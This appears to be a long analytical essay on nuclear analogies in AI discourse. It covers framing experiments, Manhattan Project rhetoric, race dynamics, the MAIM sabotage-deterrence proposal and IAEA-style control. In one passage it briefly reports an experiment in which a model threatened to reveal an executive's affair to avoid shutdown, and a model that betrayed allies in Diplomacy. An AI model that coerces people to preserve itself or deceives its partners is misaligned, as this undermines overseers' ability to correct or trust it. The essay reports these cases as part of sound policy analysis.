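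A German version had a similarly borderline result. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found the expected effect among 115 participants, but only after leaving out the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally, and with a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction.

In pooled experiments, metaphor is slightly more persuasive than literal language on average, though the results vary a lot. So one word could plausibly shift people's views on policy a little, but not transform them. The nuclear comparison might have a larger effect than calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" did, because it often comes with a whole argument and many people have less settled opinions about AI than about crime. It might also have a smaller one, since most people have heard it before.

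### Human-like words and a packet of warnings

Critics of AI journalism often object to sentences in which a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' opinions. They used answers from 815 Americans who had no computing background and passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read a packet of seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half the packets used human-like language and half avoided it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

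Participants answered questions before and after reading, giving 13 measures of opinion, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They warned that small effects could still build up over years of reading.

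The remaining 97 people read a packet of warnings about AI, which the researchers included to check that their survey could detect a change of opinion, and it could. The table compares these readers' scores with the average across the four packets of neutral articles. Higher scores mean a more positive view of AI's effect on society, more confidence in safety testing, or more agreement that people could lose control.

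| Opinion, on a five-point scale | Before the warnings | After the warnings | Change | Average change after neutral articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.19 |
| People could lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.54 |

The first two changes are substantial for one sitting, and Hou and colleagues found strong evidence for both. Oddly, the third change was that people seemed slightly less worried about losing control after reading the warnings, probably because the questions had changed. The earlier questions were about such things as relying too much on AI, and the later ones were about more extreme possibilities, such as being unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read the warnings. The warnings may therefore have left them more worried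 than a neutral article would have, though Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the group and found it inconclusive.

The packet did contain nuclear comparisons. Its first article, from the Center for AI Safety, described how a Soviet officer, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The second, a *New York Times* profile of Geoffrey Hinton, ended with his paraphrase of Oppenheimer. But the packet also described a chatbot that posted offensive tweets and a model that betrayed its allies in the board game Diplomacy. The third article described an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down.

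Any of these stories could have changed people's minds, and nobody read the same packet with the nuclear passages removed. The survey also did not ask whether people expected a sudden catastrophe or a gradual one, or which policies they wanted. Even if the nuclear passages caused the whole change, the results could not show whether those passages make readers neglect slow dangers.

Hou and colleagues suggested that a text's content may matter more than its style. A nuclear comparison involves both. "AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons" is a claim about how bad things could get, and someone who trusts the writer has a good reason to worry more after reading it. Critics of nuclear imagery argue that this reader will also assume the danger is sudden, although the claim is only about its severity.

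### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics including Gebru, Bender and their colleagues think dramatic warnings about AI distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

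People were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which holds that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last.

Institutions differ from individuals because money a government spends on one risk is unavailable for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like language, notes that the experiments do not settle how existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

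Hoes and Gilardi also compared future catastrophe with present harm, whereas criticism of nuclear imagery is mostly about two kinds of future catastrophe, sudden and gradual. A person could worry about a sudden AI takeover and about biased hiring software without considering that people might lose their influence gradually, over several decades.

People who worry more about AI tend to be more supportive of regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found this in a 2023 survey of Americans, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it across seven countries. These correlations cannot show that frightening people would change their politics. Bullock and colleagues also cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about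 technology. A nuclear comparison might likewise increase support for regulation in general without leading people to prefer the kinds that governments apply to nuclear weapons.

### The metaphors people choose for themselves

In experiments, researchers supply the comparison, but people also have their own. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They surveyed about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and collected 11,790 usable answers. The study measured how often members of the public choose comparisons like those Maas catalogued.

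Cheng and colleagues used software to group similar answers, then refined the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a friend, a library, a thief and a god. Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, according to measures based on language models. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

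The metaphors and the attitudes they implied accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. Metaphors may influence trust, but people who already distrust AI companies may also choose "thief" for that reason. The survey asked for the best metaphor for how AI works. Someone who thought AI was as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb might still say it works like a library, so the answers are a poor guide to how people imagine the danger.

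### Korea, Munich and the war in Vietnam

A few officials and company heads make many of the important decisions about AI, so their beliefs matter as well as the public's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians use talk of an AI arms race with China as a reason to avoid regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to win was to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But a senator who already disliked regulation might use the race as an argument without having been persuaded by it.

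Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came close to testing arms-race language on the public in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Some respondents read a nationalist case for leading in AI, others a warning about the dangers of an arms race, and others an appeal to common humanity. Support for military investment in AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China, so people did not seem to see the two as alternatives. Because the messages made different arguments, the experiment could not isolate the effect of calling the competition a race.

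In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong faced the same problem with officials. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam and sent large numbers of American ground troops to the South. He and his advisers often cited Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and the Korean War. Sceptics thought the officials had chosen war for other reasons and used history to justify it.

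Khong argued that an analogy can help officials define a situation, judge the stakes and think of a response. It can then help them estimate whether each option would succeed, whether it would be morally right and what dangers it would bring. He then read declassified memos and meeting records and interviewed former officials to see whether they used analogies for these purposes in private, before they had a decision to defend.

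Officials did use historical comparisons in their own thinking about Vietnam, and the comparison with Korea was especially important. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, wrote a long memo arguing in part that South Vietnam was not like South Korea. He would have had little reason to attack the comparison if he thought his colleagues used it only in speeches.

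One of Khong's tests was whether an explanation could account for the details of the decision. A general wish to contain communism could explain why Johnson went to war, but it was equally compatible with the much heavier bombing that some military leaders wanted. The Korean analogy could explain both the intervention and its limits. In 1950, China entered the Korean War after American-led forces advanced towards its border, and officials who had Korea in mind wanted to fight in Vietnam without provoking China again.

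This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the analogy influenced officials' thinking as well as their speeches. Officials write private memos to persuade one another, so even those may contain justifications. They could also have feared Chinese intervention in 1965 because of what China was saying and doing at the time.

A similar study of AI policy would need private records from before a decision, including the options officials rejected, and a case in which nuclear history and ordinary rivalry lead to different choices. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are not such a case, because either could explain them. Someone reasoning from the Non-Proliferation Treaty might also limit sales to friendly countries and offer them peaceful uses of AI in return for inspections. Someone who mainly wanted to stay ahead of China would have less reason to do either. If officials seriously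 discussed the first approach in private and cited the treaty, that would suggest the comparison had influenced them.

Much of this evidence is secret or belongs to companies, but lawsuits have released some of it. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether they should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, shows that Altman used the comparison in private, although he was also trying to win Musk's support. He proposed that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit, which is nearly the opposite of how the Manhattan Project treated the bomb. He seems to have borrowed the idea of gathering the best scientists for an urgent project, but not the secrecy or government control. Applying Khong's method would mean checking which other comparisons the founders discussed,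 and whether any of them explains the plan better.

### An experiment on the nuclear comparison

A fairly simple experiment could test whether the charge against nuclear imagery holds for ordinary readers. Everyone would read the same account of how people might permanently lose control of AI, with no mention of how quickly it would happen. One group would also read a comparison with nuclear weapons, another a comparison with climate change, and a third a neutral sentence of the same length. All three versions would describe the possible harm as equally severe.

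The climate group is essential because climate change is also a global danger, but one that most people know builds up over decades. If the only other group were given no comparison, researchers could not tell whether the nuclear version made people expect something sudden or simply something terrible.

The researchers would first need to ask a separate group what each comparison brings to mind, because "nuclear" may suggest Hiroshima to one reader and Chernobyl to another. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this step by asking people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. A fourth group could read a comparison with nuclear power stations, to show whether any effect comes from the bomb or from nuclear technology in general.

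After reading, participants would divide 100 points among several outcomes by how likely they thought each was, including a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of influence and no catastrophe. They would then choose between pairs of randomly varied policy packages, a method that *Governing Artificial Intelligence* used to study preferences about AI regulation. The packages might include a secret government project, international inspections, or a rule that people must keep control of certain public services. Participants would have to choose because many would otherwise support every policy.

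If the nuclear group gave more points to sudden takeover than either the climate or the neutral group, that would strongly support the charge. If both comparisons made people more worried without changing which outcome they expected, the nuclear one would probably be adding little besides seriousness. If the nuclear and neutral groups answered alike while the climate group expected something slower, people might already imagine AI catastrophe as sudden, perhaps after years of films and headlines, so that another mention of the bomb makes no difference.

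The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as big as the one in the later crime experiment (61.0% versus 53.4%), researchers would need about 660 people in each group, or roughly 2,000 for three groups. Detecting a gap half as big would take about 8,000 in total, which is still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Researchers should also question participants again a month later, because a change of opinion that lasts ten minutes is unlikely to affect how anyone votes.

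## How has the comparison shaped talk of an AI race and of deterrence?

American officials have invoked the Manhattan Project to call for an AI race, while strategists have proposed a way of stopping one based on mutual assured destruction. Both comparisons depend on claims about what happened between 1939 and 1991, so we can check how well they fit.

### What officials called a Manhattan Project

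In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that equals or beats people at every mental task, according to MeriTalk. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reported that leading AI companies would get long-term contracts and funding. A news report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, said the commission did not specify how the government should invest the money. The commission also offered little evidence that China was running such a programme itself.

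The Energy Department, which grew out of the wartime Manhattan Project, used that name for something else. Gibbons reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a February 2025 visit to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government had enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The department mainly offered land that year. In July it chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, where private companies could build data centres and power plants.

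President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the Genesis Mission is a plan to use AI for science. The order directed the Energy Department to connect government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, and to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as biotechnology and fusion energy. It also encouraged partnerships with companies, research fellowships and scientific collaboration with other countries. Officials compared the mission's scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025), but the order included no budget, and much of the work depended on how much money Congress provided.

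In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million for the mission and agreements with 24 organisations, including several leading AI companies. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money, roughly a hundred times the first Genesis funding. In February 2026 the department published a list of 26 scientific challenges. In September 2026 the administration turned to superintelligence itself, with an executive order and an industry accord, and the companies kept control of their models.

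The same name has therefore covered contracts to build AGI, land for private data centres and a research platform for scientists. These plans share little except urgency and a rival to beat. Someone who opposes a race to superintelligence could reasonably support the Genesis Mission, but the label makes that position harder to explain.

### A race against a rival that was not close

General Groves knew that the Manhattan Project had to deliver a bomb that an aeroplane could carry. AI has no equivalent goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a definite goal, and that nobody talks about a "GDP race". The best candidate they find is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of everyone else.

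They doubt that being first would give a country a decisive advantage. If AI capability were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can also stay close by stealing a model or training their own on its answers. The bomb gave the United States less power than many people expected. During its four-year monopoly, the country could not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

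Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) describes the competition as partly a marathon, in which a country's score is its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a country could build the best model first and still fall behind by using it carelessly.

The wartime government also controlled its project from the start and hid it from the public, although Soviet spies found out about it. To create a similar monopoly today, a government would have to take over companies that already sell their models around the world. Even then, its rivals would probably notice the data centres because they are so large.

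Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project mainly because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the country's most famous physicist, told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years. The German programme stayed small, and its scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but almost everyone else kept working.

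The scientists had reason to worry in 1939, because Germans had discovered fission and nobody outside Germany could be sure what they would do with it. But the bomb project continued after its original justification had gone. So a government that speeds up AI because of China should decide in advance what evidence about China would lead it to slow down.

American officials also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. This was partly because the American success led Stalin to give his own programme top priority within weeks of Hiroshima. The United States had built its bomb in a race against Germany, which was not close to having one, and doing so helped start a race with the Soviet Union.

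Writers disagree about what this history means for people who build AI. Tallarita looked in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons its makers kept going, and heard similar reasons from AI developers today. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) concludes that somebody will almost certainly build superintelligence if it is possible. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) instead treats the Manhattan Project as evidence that scientists have considerable influence, and therefore a responsibility to use it. Rotblat's departure fits both accounts, because he was free to leave and the work went on without him.

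The comparison with Germany has an important weakness. China's AI industry is known rather than rumoured, because its companies publish models that anyone can test. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States, and the Chinese government has set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The two countries are plainly competing for customers, military advantages and prestige. It is less clear that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence first, which is the claim that would justify a crash programme.

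### How mutual sabotage is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), argues against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would probably attack it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

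Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence. If it succeeds, it might learn how to disable China's nuclear weapons and then dictate terms. If it loses control of the system, China could suffer along with everyone else. Either prospect would give China a strong reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

Each state therefore threatens to disable, or "maim", the other's project. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as paying an insider to spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres, then fire missiles at them, and eventually attack targets unrelated to AI. The steps become more severe so that the other side has several chances to back down.

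The trigger is a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Selling a chatbot or using AI to assist human researchers would not count.

The threat should deter because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings that are easy to find and hard to protect. If leaders expect to lose all of that before they finish, they have little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues thought major powers were already in this position, whether or not they had announced it. They suggested making the situation safer by telling rivals in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and finding ways to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

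### Three conditions that nuclear deterrence met

Any threat of this kind works only if a state can see what its rival is doing, and both sides know what would trigger the threatened action and believe the threat would work.

| Condition | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the rival | Radar and satellites watch for missiles | Spies or inspectors watch for progress in research |
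| Knowing the line | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, such as fully automated AI research |
| Trusting the threat | Enough weapons survive a first strike to destroy the attacker | Sabotage stops the project before it succeeds |

Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower tolerated its rival's thousands of warheads but threatened to retaliate if the rival used them. A state following Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) attacks to stop its rival from getting the technology at all, so it has to predict how a research project will turn out.

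In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states would often misjudge their rivals' AI projects. Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's success had surprised senior American officials. A state might also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence. If both sides feared such mistakes, each might attack before the other did. Spies with enough access to assess a project could probably also steal from it.

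Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, even without MAIM, and that inspections could reduce it. They are right that MAIM did not create the uncertainty, but a doctrine that treats attacks on data centres as legitimate could make leaders more willing to act on bad information.

The line is also hard to locate. Wildeford and Delaney called this a "salami slicing" problem, because a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis made a similar criticism in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. He warned that fully automated research might produce superintelligence before a rival could respond, and proposed drawing the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations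 of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most forecasts have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, though no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if a cyberattack caused a national blackout, while it would be much harder to agree that a recursion had begun. In METR's study of Anthropic, AI was driving most of the company's acceleration, but people still had to help with the most important work. A company could avoid crossing the line for a long time by keeping a few people in the process, even if they decided very little.

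The third condition, confidence that the threat would work, is the weakest. MIRI expected sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them, because a developer can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both down but never halted them. These games are limited evidence, because Abecassis had seen only a few and the players were guessing too.

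Delaying a state's attempt may not be enough to deter it. Suppose a government values world dominance at 100 and would lose 5 by making the attempt. If sabotage defeats the attempt 90% of the time, trying is still worth 0.1 × 100 − 5, or 5. To deter this government, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time or bring further losses. The more a state believes it would gain from superintelligence, the harder it is to deter, and MAIM is based on the assumption that the gain is enormous.

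Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well continue. A harsher penalty would give the state a reason to stop, but would require threatening a wider war. The attacker would also take a serious risk. Wildeford and Delaney noted that American policy in 2018 allowed for nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might be too frightened to carry out its threat.

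Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. They hoped only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states could set up a more reliable system with inspections, which is a more modest aim than MAIM's name suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought deterrence might gain some time, but expected better chips and algorithms to reduce the need for huge data centres, leaving fewer targets.

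### A better nuclear precedent for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja said that the parallel with mutual assured destruction was only a teaching aid, and that critics should not judge MAIM by how well the parallel fits. They compared MAIM's method to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer, and attacks on nuclear programmes have a less encouraging history than deterrence does.

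In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it thought would help Iraq build nuclear weapons. Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and asked whether the Soviet Union might help, but they decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The United States also let the Soviet Union build its first bomb without attacking. These cases suggest that states often tolerate a powerful rival's dangerous project, and that a weaker state may hide its work after an attack instead of giving up.

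A superintelligence might frighten governments more than a first atomic bomb did, so they could behave differently next time. Still, the words "mutual assured" will probably remind people of mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that many credit with keeping the peace for four decades. They would have more reason for doubt if the name reminded them of the raid on Iraq.

### Can talk of a race start one?

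Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country can cause a race by acting as if one has begun. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its spending showed that it was racing to AGI. They add that governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved between countries. This evidence is more than a year old, and companies now compete even harder. But competition between companies, many of them American, does not show that two governments are racing each other.

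The Cold War provides a good example of this danger. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States built about a thousand new missiles anyway, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. It would probably have built many missiles in any case, but the American build-up gave its leaders another reason to hurry.

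Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to explain the choice. The table shows how good each outcome is for one country, first as supporters of racing see it, and then after corrections for the risk of catastrophe if both countries race and for doubts that the winner could dominate.

| Outcome | Case for racing | Adding the risk of catastrophe | Adding doubts about dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
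| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. But if both race, each gets 2, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, also found that the United States and China could end up in this position if each feared giving the other a decisive lead.

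In the final column, racing no longer brings any benefit if the rival holds back, but it is still better than being the only one to hold back. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore never do worse by racing, so the argument for restraint depends on whether restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

Restraint can be the better choice even if it only partly influences the rival. Suppose the rival will certainly race if this country does, so racing brings 1 in the final column. If the rival still has a 50% chance of racing when this country holds back, restraint brings 1.5 on average. Restraint remains better as long as that chance is below two-thirds. Even with the numbers in the first column, it is better if the chance is below one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant their numbers to show only which outcomes are better, so these limits are illustrations, but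 they show why predictions about China matter so much. An official who says that China will race no matter what is assuming that U.S. restraint cannot influence China, which rules out the main argument for restraint.

Gibbons argues that the US government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy. A government that believes it is in a race will find it hard to set aside that time.

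Spending more on safety may not solve the problem. In the race model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz reviewed, safety work can increase danger by encouraging earlier release. For example, suppose a new system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if a company releases it today and a 2% chance if it waits a year. The company will accept a risk of up to 10% to beat a competitor, so it waits, and the risk is 2%. If safety researchers halve both figures, the company releases the system today at a 10% risk, which is five times the risk without their work.

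This outcome is not inevitable. If the researchers had reduced today's risk to 1%, releasing early would have been safer than waiting was before their work. The model also suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, since either could lose the lead through a small delay. Safety research is therefore most likely to help when a law, an agreement with the rival, or some other constraint stops developers from using all of the safety improvement to go faster.

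### Two lessons from the Cold War

People who want the United States and China to cooperate can appeal to the same history as those who want a race. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962, set up a direct line between their leaders the next year, and agreed to limit some of their weapons in 1972, during a period of reduced tension known as détente. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped MAIM would lead to something similar, because states that can damage each other's AI projects have a reason to negotiate. Others want to get there without threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the two countries reassure each other, show restraint and make themselves more resilient.

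These plans disagree about how well AI projects should be protected. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also start from what stabilised the nuclear rivalry, but they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt. In the Cold War, submarines and underground silos let each side survive a first strike, so neither had to attack in a panic. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects too heavily, because a rival that cannot sabotage a project may resort to war.

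Both sides can point to the Cold War because the superpowers protected their missiles but also agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Which policy is the better model for AI depends on whether a country could survive being second to develop superintelligence. If it could, resilience would give it time to catch up and less reason to attack. But no amount of resilience would reassure the losing country if the first superintelligence would allow one state to rule the rest.

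The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks such comparisons can be falsely comforting because the people who make them know, even if nobody mentions it, that the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race without a nuclear war. The superpowers also had time to learn. The agreements of 1972 came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence in months or years.

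## Can AI be controlled between countries as nuclear material is?

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, when no other country had the bomb. That plan failed, and governments later agreed to much narrower inspections. These work largely because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. People who want international control of AI have therefore looked for something inspectors could measure in the same way.

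### The plan of 1946

The American plan began with a report that Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants wrote for the State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a United Nations authority to own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system broke down. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb.

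Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). By then he had changed the plan considerably. Under his version, private companies would keep mining and refining uranium. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The Soviet Union would have to accept a survey of its uranium before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets, then abandon the process and keep its bombs.

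The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with the steps in the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, so the United States would disarm before anyone had set up reliable checks. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, so a fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. American officials had lost hope by mid-1946, and both sides carried on mainly for propaganda.

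An AI agreement would face the same problem of who goes first. If inspectors survey every data centre before anyone slows down, the trailing country reveals its weaknesses while the leader keeps its models. If the leader stops first, it has to trust that nobody is hiding a project. AI may also be harder to bargain over than nuclear weapons. A state that can already survive a first strike and retaliate gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe don't see the value of better AI levelling off in the same way.

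### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty asked for much less than Baruch had. It banned new nuclear-armed states in exchange for a promise of disarmament. It also gave states that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, as the nuclear scholar Ankit Panda explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

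Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for 18 years after the treaty opened for signature, because the treaty set no limit on the arsenals of states that already had nuclear weapons.

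Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviewed, write that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the United States and China will reach a similar agreement on AI until the two countries share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

The treaty requires IAEA inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China voluntarily let the agency into some civilian sites, but it does not check their weapons programmes. An AI agency would have to inspect those two countries above all, because they have most of the computing power. Treaties between the superpowers are therefore a better precedent than the IAEA for those inspections, which would be the hardest part of the job.

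### How inspectors count plutonium

The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 103 kg, the missing 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", and they have to work out whether it is a measurement error or a theft. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

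The agency sets its goals in terms of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, but the agency's figure is higher because it allows for losses in manufacturing. Critics think 8 kg is too high, because the American government has since stated that 4 kg of plutonium can be enough.

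Counting can fail even with nuclear material. If a large plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Iraq also ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, though states can refuse to sign it.

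Inspectors also cannot punish anyone. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspectors could report this to the Security Council, but other governments had to decide how to respond.

### From uranium to chips

OpenAI's founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The agency would inspect, audit and safety-test any project above a certain level of ability or computing power, and could restrict how developers used the resulting systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported a similar idea that summer. The Decoder reported that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in 2026 for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development if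 necessary.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is closer to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under its three commitments, as Hatz describes them, members would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and keep chips and other essential inputs away from countries that stayed out. Sharing the benefits would give poorer countries a reason to join, but sharing nuclear technology has had mixed results. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974.

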